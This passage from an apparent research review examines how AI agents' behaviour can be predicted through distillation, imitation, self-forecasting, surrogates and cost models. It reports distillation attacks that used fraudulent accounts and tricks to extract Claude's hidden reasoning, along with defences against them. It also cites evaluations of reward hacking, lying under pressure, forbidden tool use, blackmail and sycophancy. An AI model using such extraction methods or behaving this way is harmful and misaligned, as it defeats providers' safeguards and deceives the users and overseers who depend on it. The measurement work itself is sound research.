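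With a 1.5-billion-parameter model drafting for a 32-billion-parameter one, the system answered 81.5% of questions in mathematics, science and programming correctly, compared with 82.0% for the large model alone. It ran 1.68 times as fast, so it must have kept many of the small model's steps. This suggests a small model can often take a step that serves the same purpose as the large model's, even when the wording differs. Similar accuracy doesn't prove the answers were the same, though. The system also needs careful judging, because accuracy fell to 60.9% when the small model made every judgement itself. On a set of competition problems, it fell from 68.5% to 35.9%.

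A looser standard can also test whether a step is correct instead of whether the large model would have taken it. *Vanguard* (Mao, Fan and colleagues, 2026) kept a small model's step if a separate model judged it correct. A 2-billion-parameter model proposed four actions at each step on a website, and an 8-billion-parameter model took over when none looked good enough. On unfamiliar websites, the combination chose the right action 66.8% of the time, compared with 63.3% for the larger model alone. That makes it a better agent, but it would have mispredicted the larger model wherever it was right and the larger model was wrong.

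### Predicting where the agent ends up

Runs can take different paths without much change in how often they succeed. The speculative system of Xu and colleagues sometimes took a different path from the target running alone, mainly because processing several requests together changes the rounding. In 16 comparisons on tasks with tools, the number of successes rose in eight, fell in five and stayed the same in three, and it never changed by more than three tasks out of 40 or 60. The target still chose every action, so these results show only that small disturbances to the path need not change the success rate, not that a surrogate on its own path would succeed as often.

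Chen and colleagues used an untrained 35-billion-parameter model to predict a particular later action directly, without predicting the actions in between. With up to 32 guesses, it was right 23.7% of the time for the next action and 7.7% of the time for the action ten steps ahead. Its chance of predicting the whole chain of ten was effectively zero. If the goal is only to know whether an agent will eventually run a certain command, predicting that directly may therefore work better than predicting the path one action at a time.

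## How much fidelity does a distilled or extracted imitator lose?

A predictor that expects to face the same target many times can train a student model to imitate it. Students tend to pick up a target's wording and general working habits but reproduce its individual choices less reliably. In *When Agents Look the Same*, Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 14-billion-parameter model on 200 recorded runs of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Its wording became much more like Claude's, but its agreement with Claude about which optional tools to use rose only from 55% to 60%.

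### Three ways to train a student

The training methods differ mainly in what the trainer must get from the target. Let T(v) be the target's probability for token v after a given text, and S(v) the student's. Standard distillation minimises the cross-entropy between them at each position in a set of texts:

−Σ T(v) log S(v)

The trainer needs the target's probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the target and student normally have to share a vocabulary. Trainers often raise the temperature of both models' distributions during training. According to Stanton and colleagues, a very high temperature gives every token's score equal importance, even when the token is unlikely. A moderate temperature, such as 4, focuses a small student's training on the target's most likely outputs.

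If the target returns only text, the trainer collects its answer y to each prompt x and makes that answer more probable under the student. The loss is

−log S(y | x) = −Σ log S(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

With unlimited text sampled at temperature 1, this loss is also smallest when the student's distribution equals the target's. But estimating the probabilities from text takes many samples. For the trading agent from earlier, which buys with probability 0.1, estimating that probability with a standard error of 0.02 takes 225 samples of the same situation, while a single query that returns probabilities gives it exactly. Text that the target generated at temperature zero would never include a purchase.

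A student can also learn from its own text. The student writes an answer, the target reads it and returns its own probabilities at each position, and the trainer moves the student's probabilities towards them. Ramesh, Sengupta and Chakraborty (2025), in *On the Generalization vs Fidelity Paradox in Knowledge Distillation*, tested a version that mixes this with ordinary distillation:

(1 − λ) · (average D on fixed texts) + λ · (average D on the student's texts)

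D measures the difference between T and S, and λ, which they set to 0.5, is the weight on the student's own text. The student learns what the target would do after the student's mistakes, which limits the compounding errors described in the previous section. This method needs the most access, because the target has to process new text throughout training and return its probabilities for that text. Ishmam and Marino point out that this is impossible with closed models, which return only text, so they had the teacher rewrite the student's failed runs instead.

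The choice of D affects which errors a student makes. Suppose a trading agent's probabilities are 0.6 for "hold", 0.3 for "sell" and 0.1 for "buy", and a small student cannot match them. Training can produce one of two students. The first gives probabilities of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3, in the same order. The second holds two thirds of the time, sells one third of the time and never buys.

| Measure | First student | Second student (never buys) |
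|---|---|---|
| KL(T, S) | 0.13 | Infinite |
| KL(S, T) | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Total variation distance | 0.2 | 0.1 |

Standard distillation minimises KL(T, S), which heavily penalises a student for ruling out something the target does. The reverse, KL(S, T), penalises the student for doing things the target rarely does. Some trainers of language models prefer the reverse form because it discourages unlikely text. The resulting student may be closer to the target overall, as the second one is here, but it would be useless for forecasting a rare and harmful action.

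### Better students are not always closer copies

Stanton and colleagues (2021) showed that a student can fail to match its teacher even when it has the capacity to do so. With enough examples, a small network for recognising digits agreed with its teacher on over 99% of test images. A larger network for recognising 100 kinds of object stayed well short of that, even though it had the same design as its teacher. Extra training images raised this student's agreement with its teacher but lowered its accuracy, because it had already been more accurate than the teacher. Stanton and colleagues identified the training process as a key cause of the mismatch, since students failed to match their teachers even on the training images.

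In 2023, Arnav Gudibande and colleagues found that chatbots trained on ChatGPT's answers copied its style convincingly but gained little of its ability on tasks that the training data barely covered.

Ramesh and colleagues tested whether the gap between accuracy and fidelity also appears in language models. They trained student models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters and evaluated them on 19 sets of tasks in mathematics, common sense and following instructions. Distillation helped the smallest students most. Compared with ordinary fine-tuning, it raised average mathematics performance by 10.4% for the 0.5-billion-parameter model but by only 0.2% for the 7-billion-parameter model.

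In mathematics, Ramesh and colleagues found no significant correlation between a student's accuracy and how often it gave the same final answer as its teacher. Students that performed well also did not always reproduce the teacher's reasoning, as measured by BLEU, which counts overlapping sequences of words and so treats a paraphrase as a difference. Someone who only wants to predict final answers can ignore the reasoning result, but the lack of correlation is still a problem.

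Another of their results suggests low fidelity. If students copied their teachers closely, better teachers should produce better students, but in mathematics the rank correlation between teachers' and students' average performance was −0.01. This isn't conclusive, since a small student may lack the capacity to benefit from a better teacher.

The training method made little difference to average performance in mathematics and common sense. But the two methods that used the teacher's probabilities clearly improved how well the students followed instructions, while training on the teacher's text alone did not. A predictor with access only to text may therefore lose more fidelity on open-ended tasks than on questions with one short answer.

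The amount of data matters too. In *Revisiting Knowledge Distillation*, Lanzillotta, Sarnthein and colleagues (2025) compared students trained on a teacher's probabilities with students trained on the correct labels, using different fractions of the teacher's training data. The table gives their accuracy on CIFAR-100, a set of images in 100 categories.

| Share of the data | Correct labels | Teacher's probabilities | Gain (points) |
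|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 12.4% | 22.2% | 9.8 |
| 10% | 35.4% | 60.8% | 25.5 |
| 20% | 53.2% | 69.9% | 16.7 |
| 40% | 65.7% | 74.4% | 8.8 |
| 100% | 74.4% | 76.5% | 2.1 |

Across experiments by Lanzillotta and colleagues, which included language models, distillation reached the same performance with about a third of the data. The benefit came from the teacher's particular probabilities, because softening the correct labels by giving every wrong category the same small probability raised accuracy on CIFAR-100 by only about half a point. With little data, the distilled image classifiers also processed images internally more like their teachers than the other students did.

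This suggests that a predictor limited to a few thousand queries should try hard to get probabilities. But these figures measure accuracy on the task, and the comparison students learned from correct labels, so the figures don't show how much more fidelity a student gains from a target's probabilities than from its text.

### How closely do agent students follow their teachers?

An agent's habits are easier to copy than its exact behaviour. *Agent trajectories as programs* (Oderinwale, 2026) compared 284 runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with 498 by SWE-agent-LM-32B, a 32-billion-parameter student trained on Claude's recorded runs. Both models worked on software problems from SWE-bench Verified in the same scaffold.

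The student used all of the teacher's action types, such as searching, editing and running tests, but spread its actions less evenly across them, with entropy 0.41 bits lower. At the finer level of individual tool signatures, the student shared only 20.4% of the teacher's signatures in its successful runs and 19.3% in its failed runs. That difference is too small to support Oderinwale's suggestion that closer imitation could improve the student's success rate.

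Oderinwale also measured how far apart the agents' overall mixes of actions were, using the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

JSD(P, Q) = H((P + Q)/2) − ½H(P) − ½H(Q)

H is the entropy in bits. The divergence is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions that never overlap.

| Comparison | Divergence |
|---|---|
| Teacher and its student, same scaffold | 0.25 |
| Different generations of one model family | 0.52 |
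| The same model in two scaffolds | 0.53 |

The student and its teacher were more alike than any other pair among the ten agents, but with a divergence of 0.25, the student was still far from a perfect copy. By standard inequalities, that divergence implies a total variation distance between 0.25 and about 0.57. A classifier given only the pattern of actions in a run identified the right agent 85.7% of the time, and the student was one of the two easiest agents to identify, so it had evidently kept or developed habits of its own.

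These comparisons pool actions across all runs, so they don't show whether the student would take the same action as the teacher in the same situation. Two agents can edit files equally often but edit different files at different times.

Yang and colleagues come closer to measuring individual choices. They noticed that two agents can look similar because a task leaves them no alternative. Any agent that cancels a flight reservation must call the cancellation tool, but it can choose whether to look up the reservation first. They therefore ran many models on each task and classed a tool as mandatory if every successful model used it, and optional if only some did. Their main measure is the share of optional tools that two agents either both use or both skip. Including mandatory tools would have raised the measured agreement between Claude and models from other companies by about 12 percentage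 points on average.

Two other measures compare the order of the agents' actions (for example, whether they check a record after changing it) and their use of one tool's results in later calls. A separate language model rated how similar the agents' wording was, from 1 to 5. The table shows how the 14-billion-parameter student's scores changed after training on Claude's 200 runs. DeepSeek R1, which had no part in the training, is a control.

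| Measure | Similarity to Claude | Similarity to DeepSeek R1 |
|---|---|---|
| Optional tools | 0.55 → 0.60 | 0.58 → 0.41 |
| Order of actions | 0.50 → 0.58 | 0.63 → 0.49 |
| Reuse of results | 0.73 → 0.99 | 0.71 → 0.87 |
| Wording (1 to 5) | 2.03 → 3.39 | 2.00 → 2.81 |

The student's choice of tools moved towards Claude's and away from R1's, so it learned something specific to its teacher. But each choice was only whether to use a tool, so 60% agreement is only slightly better than tossing a coin. The student's wording and its reuse of results changed much more. Part of that change was general improvement, because the scores for both also rose when Yang and colleagues compared the student with R1.

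More data or a larger student might do better. Among the 18 models Yang and colleagues compared, the reasoning version of Kimi K2 agreed with Claude on 82.6% of optional tools, slightly more than Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1, at 81.0%. Anthropic accuses Moonshot, Kimi's developer, of collecting millions of Claude's answers, but neither source establishes that those answers were used to train this version of Kimi. In a breakdown by outcome, Kimi and Claude agreed on 66% of optional tools in tasks that both completed, but on only 36% in tasks that both failed.

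The scaffold can matter more than the training. In a small test on 14 tasks, GPT-5 and Claude agreed on 21% of optional tools in a plain scaffold and on 76% in OpenHands, which instructs agents to combine actions and use efficient tools. In Oderinwale's figures, moving a model to another scaffold changed its mix of actions about twice as much as replacing it with its student. A predictor that trains an excellent student but guesses the target's scaffold may lose most of the benefit.

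Differences in ability also limit fidelity. In Ishmam and Marino's experiments with web agents, the teacher, GPT-5.5, completed 70.9% of tasks. A 4-billion-parameter student completed 29.8% after imitating the teacher's full responses, and 41.1% after also learning from the teacher's corrections to its failed runs. Even if the better student succeeded only where the teacher did, their outcomes would differ on about 30% of tasks, compared with about 41% for the student trained only by imitation. Other students may come much closer, but a student will mispredict the teacher's success or failure at least as often as the difference between their success rates.

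### Copying a closed model through its answers

A predictor without access to the target's weights can collect training text by querying the target. AI companies have done this to copy the abilities of each other's models. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), three Chinese labs gathered over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Anthropic attributes over 150,000 to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. The campaigns focused on reasoning, programming and tool use.

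Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers further campaigns up to August 2026. ClawBeat's summary of press coverage, *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026), reports that one campaign Anthropic attributes to Alibaba involved 151 million exchanges.

A predictor may need far less data than a lab that wants to copy a model's general abilities. Xu and colleagues' small model, for example, learned to guess an agent's next action from about 1,000 recorded actions per set of tasks, although it did badly on other kinds of task. To use such a narrow imitator, the predictor has to know in advance which decisions it will want to forecast.

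The responses to queries may also leave out the most useful text. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and the seller may show users only a summary of it. *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026), a Chinese news report, describes Anthropic's test of the effect. Students trained on Claude Opus 4.8's full reasoning scored 80.4% on SWE-bench Verified, compared with 71.8% for students trained on summaries. The 8.6-point gap is a loss of ability, and the loss of fidelity could be larger or smaller. Prediction is still possible when the reasoning is hidden, since Xu and colleagues' small model made its predictions without seeing its target's reasoning.

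Sellers are also making this text harder to collect. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports early evidence that new methods have cut the data distillers obtain by around 90% to 99%. The defences it describes stop new accounts from editing Claude's earlier context, a technique distillers had used to extract hidden reasoning. They also block requests designed to reveal that reasoning, for instance by asking Claude to translate it into another language. Accounts that keep trying face tighter usage limits.

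An imitator can also go out of date. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. A lab does this to get better training data, but someone using an imitator for prediction would have to do it to keep up with the target. In Oderinwale's comparison, different generations of the same model family were about twice as far apart as the teacher and its student. An imitator of the old version could therefore lose more fidelity from a major update than it lost in training, though smaller updates may matter less.

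The target agent may have private instructions and tools that never appear in answers to an outsider's questions. A predictor that can observe the agent at work therefore gets better training data than one that can only question the underlying model.

### How many predictions pay for a student?

A student has a high fixed cost and a low cost per run, while full emulation has little fixed cost and a high cost per run. Let F be the cost of producing the student, c the cost of running it once, C the cost of one full run and N the number of runs. The two options cost the same when F + Nc = NC, so the break-even point is

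N = F/(C − c)

Oderinwale gives an average cost of $0.78 per software task for a full run of Claude 3.7. The other prices here are assumptions. Suppose the predictor buys 1,000 of the target's runs as training data ($780), spends $720 on computing to train the student, and can then run the student for $0.03 per task. The fixed cost is $1,500 and each student run saves $0.75, so the predictor recovers the fixed cost after 2,000 student runs.

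| Change to the example | Fixed cost | Saving per run | Break-even |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1,500 | $0.75 | 2,000 runs |
| Predictor already has the transcripts | $720 | $0.75 | 960 runs |
| Ten times the data and training | $15,000 | $0.75 | 20,000 runs |
| Student costs half as much as the target to run | $1,500 | $0.39 | about 3,850 runs |
| Full run costs $3.42, as with Claude 3 Opus | $4,140 | $3.39 | about 1,220 runs |

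A more expensive target doesn't lower the break-even point by much, because its training data costs more too. If the predictor has to buy n full runs as training data, the break-even point is above n whatever the prices, so a student trained on 1,000 purchased runs has to replace more than 1,000 further runs before it saves money.

If the predictor would otherwise run the target ten times per decision to estimate its probabilities, the student in the first row saves as many runs over 200 decisions as its training used.

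If the developer replaces the target after 90 days, the predictor in the first row needs about 22 runs a day to break even before it has to train again. Training on the target's probabilities can also take more computation, because the target has to process the training texts. Lanzillotta and colleagues measured the computation used for three pairings of teacher and student. In two of them, distillation used computation less efficiently than training on ordinary text, even though it needed less data.

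The formula treats a student's forecast as worth as much as a full run's. If the student is wrong more often, the cost of its extra mistakes reduces the saving on each run. In the first row, a student that makes one extra mistake per ten forecasts never pays for itself if each mistake costs $7.50 or more.

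## Can a model predict another by role-playing it or studying its record?

A predictor can ask another language model to play the target or forecast its behaviour, or it can fit statistics to the target's past behaviour. None of these methods requires a copy of the target or a student model trained on its outputs. Language models can often imitate each other's style well, but this is weak evidence that they will make the same choices. In tests of nine kinds of behaviour, the best predictions overall came from the average behaviour of other models, which works only where the target behaves much as they do.

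### Role-play

A machine passes Turing's original test if a human judge can't tell it from a person. *Generalizing the Turing Test to Interactive Agents* (Mitropolsky, Neumarker and colleagues, 2026) replaces the people with language models. An imitator poses as another model, the target. The judge, a fresh copy of the target, questions either the imitator or a second copy of the target and decides whether its partner is the same model as itself.

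The experiment had 2,160 trials with nine models. The table shows how often the other eight models, acting as judges, accepted each imitator as a copy of themselves. In a second version of the test (945 trials), the imitator could first question a specimen, meaning another fresh copy of the target.

| Imitator | Accepted | Accepted after questioning a specimen |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 0.91 | 0.91 |
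| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.74 | 0.71 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.73 | 0.79 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.72 | 0.69 |
| Grok 4.20 | 0.57 | 0.54 |
| Mistral Large | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.40 | 0.43 |
| Ministral 8B | 0.38 | 0.19 |

Questioning a specimen had mixed effects. A single question was enough to make Gemini's imitation of Opus almost impossible to detect, but questioning halved Ministral's score and made Gemini worse at imitating Mistral Large. Mitropolsky and colleagues read ten transcripts from pairs where questioning had hurt and found that imitators sometimes caricatured the target's style.

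Good judges detected imitation more often in longer conversations. When Gemini posed as Opus, Opus detected it 40% of the time after one question and 90% of the time after three or more. When Opus posed as Gemini, detection rose from 20% to 70–80%. Ministral accepted Gemini's imitation nearly every time, however many questions it asked.

A lenient judge therefore inflates an imitator's score. Ministral accepted its own copy in 25 of 25 trials, but it also accepted Qwen's imitation in 23 of 25. GPT-5.4 was too strict. It rejected Gemini's imitation in 36 of 38 trials and Opus's in 39 of 40, but it also rejected its own copy in 32 of 39, so an exact copy would score only 0.18 with GPT-5.4 as judge.

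This also distorts the comparison between imitators, because every imitator except GPT-5.4 had to fool GPT-5.4 as a judge. Without that judge, Gemini and Opus would each score about 0.82, which roughly halves GPT-5.4's lead.

### Why sounding alike is weak evidence

The imitator only has to say something the judge finds plausible, because the test never compares its answer with the one the target would have given. In one conversation, Opus asked Gemini, "Are you performing 'Claude-ness' more than you normally would?" Gemini admitted that it was exaggerating, and Opus took the admission as typical of Claude and accepted it.

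Even an ideal judge would miss differences that matter to a predictor. Suppose a target cooperates with probability 0.7 in a prisoner's dilemma and a role-player cooperates with probability 0.5. The total variation distance between their choices is 0.2. A judge who sees one choice, equally likely to come from either of them, can identify who made it at most ½ + 0.2/2, or 60%, of the time. Yet a predictor that runs the role-player once and forecasts the same choice is right only 50% of the time, while the noise ceiling is 70%.

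The judges also relied heavily on style. Of the 2,817 conversations with questions that Mitropolsky and colleagues could classify, 88.5% included a question about things like identity, style or formatting, and 62.6% included one about things like mathematics, logic or facts. When the researchers told Opus to ignore style and identity, it detected Qwen in 7 of 25 trials, down from 24. When they also told it to ask hard questions, the number rose to 15. Some of the questions may have been easy enough for both models to answer correctly. Matching answers to such questions would be little help in predicting how either model would handle a less clear-cut decision.

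A role-player can also fail the test and still be a good predictor. If copies of the target share a password and the judge asks for it, a role-player that doesn't know the password will fail, even if it would make every decision as the target does.

### Can a model predict itself better than others can?

A more direct test is to ask for a forecast and check it against the target's behaviour. *Looking Inward* (Binder, Chua and colleagues, 2024) used this test to find out whether models know things about themselves that other models can't learn from examples. A model was shown a prompt and asked for one property of the response it would give, such as the response's second character or whether it would favour the wealth-seeking option. The model had to answer without writing out its reasoning.

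The researchers trained each model on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new tasks.

| Model being predicted | Its own accuracy | The other model's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 48.5% | 31.8% (GPT-4o) |
| GPT-4o | 49.4% | 36.6% (Llama 3.1 70B) |

Each model predicted itself better than the other did, so a difference in general ability can't explain the result. More data didn't close the gap, as GPT-4o's accuracy in predicting Llama levelled off at about 35% after 10,000 examples.

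Binder and colleagues suggest that a model may work out its response internally and then read off the property it was asked about. Self-prediction would then be a very short emulation that finishes before the model writes anything. This would explain why the models failed on longer responses. When asked about the sentiment of a film review they would write, or the main character's name in a story, they did no better than always guessing the most common answer. A forecast would save the most computation on these longer responses, because a short response takes little computation to generate in full.

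The advantage also disappeared for a more practical question, whether a model would change its answer under pressure from a user. Llama predicted its own behaviour correctly 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o predicted Llama's 76.5% of the time.

### Prediction from a record and from other models

*Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) reports a much broader test, covering fifteen prediction methods, nine evaluations and nine models from six labs. Each evaluation measures how often a model shows a particular behavior under different conditions. In the sycophancy evaluation, for example, the behavior is abandoning a correct answer when a user disagrees, and the conditions are different exam subjects.

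Each method predicted the rate for every condition. Its score is the Pearson correlation between the predicted and measured rates. The correlation is 1 if the two rise and fall exactly in proportion and 0 if they have no linear relationship.

Models that saw only a description of the situation barely predicted their own behaviour, with an average correlation of +0.04. The table shows the results for five methods that used more information:

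- **Self, record:** the target saw its own measured rates under other conditions.
- **Analyst, record:** Claude Sonnet 4 saw the same record and the target's name.
- **Self, questions:** the target saw the exact questions from the evaluation.
- **Others' forecasts:** the other models saw those questions and predicted their own behaviour, and the researchers averaged their answers.
- **Others' behaviour:** the researchers averaged the other models' measured rates.

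| Evaluation | Self, record | Analyst, record | Self, questions | Others' forecasts | Others' behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward hacking (picking a wrong answer that earns more points) | +0.44 | +0.48 | +0.29 | +0.53 | +0.89 |
| Capability (exam accuracy) | +0.10 | +0.19 | +0.43 | +0.62 | +0.83 |
| MASK (lying under pressure) | +0.21 | +0.66 | +0.20 | +0.17 | +0.73 |
| Sycophancy | +0.38 | +0.37 | +0.37 | +0.43 | +0.67 |
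| PropensityBench (using a forbidden tool) | +0.20 | +0.35 | +0.06 | +0.28 | +0.46 |
| τ² transfer (handing a customer to a human) | +0.01 | +0.22 | +0.22 | +0.21 | +0.38 |
| DiscrimEval (demographic bias) | −0.16 | −0.04 | +0.26 | +0.29 | +0.31 |
| Agentic misalignment (such as blackmail) | – | – | +0.18 | +0.32 | +0.30 |
| τ² policy (breaking an airline's rules) | +0.15 | −0.12 | +0.11 | +0.24 | −0.09 |
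| Average | +0.19 | +0.28 | +0.24 | +0.35 | +0.53 |

The analyst beat the target on six of the eight evaluations where both used the record, with by far the largest margin on MASK. Claude Sonnet 4 may just be better at reading records. To check, Blandfort and Pawar had six smaller models read their own records and each other's. The average correlation was +0.24 for a model's own record and +0.25 for another model's, so neither outsiders nor the model that produced the record have a general advantage.

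The other models' forecasts were more accurate than the target's own on seven of the nine evaluations. Averaging several forecasts probably accounts for some of this, since it cancels out individual errors. But even in single forecasts, a model's answers correlated about as strongly with other models' behaviour (+0.25) as with its own (+0.27). The answers seem to reflect general knowledge of how AI assistants behave.

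Telling the predictor which model it was predicting didn't help either. Six smaller models predicted their own and each other's exam accuracy by subject, given only the model's name. Their predictions correlated with actual accuracy at an average of +0.15 for other models and +0.16 for themselves. On PropensityBench, they gave essentially the same prediction for every model, that it would never use the forbidden tool.

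### When other models are a good guide

The average of other models works well only where models behave alike. Let r be the correlation between that average and the target's measured rates, and c the highest correlation that measurement noise allows. Blandfort and Pawar estimate the share of reliable variation that is specific to the target as

1 − (r/c)²

For example, if r = 0.6 and c = 0.9, this share is 56%. The measured share was about 4% for exam accuracy, 10% for reward hacking, and 97% for breaking the airline's rules. A predictor could therefore use other models' results to tell which exam subjects a target will do poorly in, but not when it will break a rule. The airline results are the least certain because each model's correlation is calculated from only seven conditions.

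Predictions can correlate well with actual behaviour and still get the rates wrong. The average of other models' behaviour had the smallest average error, but that error was still 18 percentage points. In the example of Alice's savings, where she needs the AI to cooperate more than 80% of the time, an error of that size could easily reverse her decision.

Asking a model about itself also adds a bias. Models given only a description of the situation underestimated their measured rates by 19 points on average, and by 42 on PropensityBench. When the question was about "capable AI agents in general", the average underestimate fell to 7 points, but the typical size of the error was 27 points, compared with 25 when the question was about the model itself.

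Running the target was not always better than asking for a forecast. In one method, another model wrote scenarios similar to those in the evaluation, and Blandfort and Pawar measured how the target behaved in them. The average correlation was only +0.14. The method did best on agentic misalignment (+0.56), but that correlation fell to +0.27 when the scenario writer could see the original material. The new scenarios copied the material's format but rarely recreated the pressures that led to misconduct. Full emulation can fail in the same way if the predictor runs the right target in the wrong situation.

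These results don't contradict those of Binder and colleagues, whose models were specially trained and predicted their response to a single prompt. Blandfort and Pawar repeated that training with Llama. Its self-reports on demographic bias improved, but predictions of its behaviour based on other models' behaviour improved about as much, so the training had probably made Llama more typical rather than more self-aware. Training Llama on its own measured rates produced some gains specific to it, but these didn't carry over broadly to other kinds of behaviour. This training also changed the behaviour Llama had learned to predict.

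### Replacing the model with a statistical fit

A small statistical model can sometimes stand in for a target that faces the same kind of decision many times. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, tried this with agents placed around a circle. At each step, every agent reads a description of the others' positions relative to its own, then moves forward, moves back or stays. Simulating 17 agents for 100 steps takes 1,700 calls to a language model.

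Their surrogate takes 15 or 39 numbers describing the other agents' positions, rather than text, and returns a probability for each of the three actions. The researchers fitted it to the language model's recorded actions, using the same kind of loss as for an imitator trained on text.

Each way of describing the positions required a separate surrogate, because the wording changed what the agents did. Two of the descriptions were tables with the same numbers under different labels. The total variation distance between GPT-5.4 mini's actions under these two tables averaged 0.29, compared with only 0.09 between repeated measurements with the same description. A predictor that is given the situation but not the target scaffold's description of it could therefore make large errors.

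All three surrogates passed a test on artificial arrangements of agents kept out of the training data. For the two table formats, however, the training data poorly covered the arrangements that agents create in live runs, and Ezaki and colleagues did not take those formats further.

The third surrogate, which used a six-number summary of the positions, failed when the researchers tested it on arrangements recorded from live runs. It often predicted that an agent would stay when the language model had moved. The surrogate had correctly learned that agents mostly stay when the others form two equal groups on opposite sides of the circle. But in a separate test, GPT-5.4 mini started moving again when one group was larger by as little as 2% of the total. The surrogate may have treated nearly balanced groups as if they were exactly balanced.

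The researchers revised the surrogate to tell these cases apart, then compared it with 44 new language-model runs, this time with the surrogate free running. Its average predictions of the agents' actions and final alignment improved, though some individual measures did not.

### Forecasting and acting on the forecast

A model can also predict an opponent well but choose its own moves badly, or the reverse. Xie, Zhao and Wilson (2026) measured the two abilities separately in *Beyond Successful Play*, using a repeated game of hide-and-seek with two hiding places. The seeker gains a point for choosing the same place as the hider and loses a point otherwise, and the hider's payoffs are reversed. The language model played against simple algorithms, so the researchers knew the exact probability of each opposing move and, for some opponents, what the algorithm predicted the language model would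 do.

Suppose an opponent will choose the first of two hiding places with probability 0.55. A seeker that forecasts 0.95 will correctly search the first place, while one that forecasts 0.45 will search the second, even though its forecast is much more accurate. The seeker's choice depends only on whether its forecast is above or below 0.5, so good results don't show that its forecasts are accurate.

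Xie and colleagues found this mismatch in practice. After training on examples of good moves, Qwen2.5-7B played better as both seeker and hider against an opponent that models how other players learn. But on a small set of recorded games, its forecasts were less accurate than always forecasting 50%, with a mean squared error of 0.131 compared with 0.052.

GPT-5.4 had more trouble working out what its opponent believed than using that information. On 54 decisions from recorded games, it chose the best action 36 times when it relied on its own estimate of the opponent's belief and 52 times when it was given the true belief. The mean squared error of its forecasts also fell, from 0.043 to 0.015. A simple rule could also turn the true belief into a good choice, so the improvement doesn't show that GPT-5.4 understood its opponent.

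Information about the opponent's design also made forecasts much more accurate. Xie and colleagues trained a version of Qwen2.5-7B to forecast the opponent's moves from the history of the game and a description of the opponent's type and settings. Its mean squared error was 0.012 with the description and 0.052 without it. When further training left the description out of half the examples, the error on games without one was about a third lower than after the same amount of training that always included it. This improved forecasts for the two more sophisticated kinds of opponent they tested but worsened them for the simplest kind.

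## What does it cost to simulate an agent's whole trajectory?

At late-2026 prices, a 50-step run costs about $2.50 in tokens with a leading model and about 5 cents with a small surrogate. Paid tools narrow the relative gap because their fees are the same for both models. The surrogate may also save little time, since a long computation takes the same time whichever model starts it.

### Why reading grows with the square of the number of steps

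A model retains nothing between calls, so many scaffolds resend the whole history at every step. The coding agents that Bai, Huang and colleagues (2026) studied in *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* carried every earlier prompt and response forward unchanged.

Suppose an agent starts with 2,000 tokens of instructions. At each step it writes 500 tokens and gets 1,500 back from a tool, so its context grows by 2,000 tokens. It reads 2,000 tokens at the first step, 4,000 at the second and 100,000 at the fiftieth. With n steps and d new tokens per step, the total is

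d(1 + 2 + … + n) = d · n(n + 1)/2

Over 50 steps, the agent reads 2,000 × 1,275 = 2.55 million tokens, although the final context contains only 100,000. Doubling the run to 100 steps almost quadruples the tokens read, to 10.1 million. The number of tokens written grows only in proportion to the number of steps. Over 50 steps, the agent writes 25,000 tokens, about 1% of all tokens read and written.

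### What caching saves

Most of this reading repeats work the provider has already done. With caching, the provider stores the results of processing a text and reuses them when the next request begins with the same text. The agent still rereads its history, but at a much lower price. The cost of a run is then

cost = N·p_new + R·p_cached + W·p_out + tools + environment

Here N = dn is the number of new tokens, R = d·n(n − 1)/2 is the number of tokens the agent rereads, W is the number it writes, and each p is a price per token. In the example, N is 100,000, R is 2.45 million and W is 25,000. The agent's own text is billed first as output and then as new input at the next step.

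The table gives prices per million tokens for a leading closed model, a leading open-weight model and a small model.

| Price per million tokens | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New input, no caching | $8 | $3 | $0.10 |
| New input, stored in the cache | $10 | $3 | $0.125 |
| Cached input | $0.20 | $0.30 | $0.01 |
| Output | $40 | $15 | $0.50 |

The Fable prices come from Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, except for cache storage. For both Claude models, the table lists five-minute cache storage at 1.25 times the ordinary input price, the rate given in Anthropic's *Pricing*. Haiku's input and output prices are the starting rates in Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5*, and its cached price comes from a comparison site's page, *Claude Haiku 5.5 API Pricing & Speed* (2026).

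The K3 figures are Kimi's published launch prices. A newer model, K3.1 Pro, is now on sale. The K3 series has a separate charge for storing text in the cache, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*. If that charge followed Anthropic's rule, it would add about 8 cents to the example.

| Cost of the 50-step run | Claude Fable 5.2 | Kimi K3 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total without caching | $21.40 | $8.03 | $0.27 |
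| New input | $1.00 | $0.30 | $0.013 |
| Rereading from the cache | $0.49 | $0.74 | $0.025 |
| Output | $1.00 | $0.38 | $0.013 |
| Total with caching | $2.49 | $1.41 | $0.05 |

Caching cuts the cost of the Fable run by 88% and the cost of the other two runs by a little over 80%. As a result, Fable costs about 50 times as much as Haiku, a smaller Claude model, instead of 80 times as much.

The comparison assumes that every model divides a text into the same number of tokens, which is only roughly true. Willison (2026) found in *Introducing Claude Haiku 5.5* that a long prompt takes about 1.25 times as many tokens with Haiku 5.5 as with its predecessor.

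Long runs can be disproportionately expensive for the small model. Willison notes that Haiku's prices rise fivefold beyond 100,000 tokens, which the context reaches at step 50. If the higher rate applies to the whole request, including cached text, a 100-step run costs about 55 cents, 11 times as much as a 50-step run. Going from 50 to 100 steps raises the cost of the Fable run only from $2.49 to $5.98.

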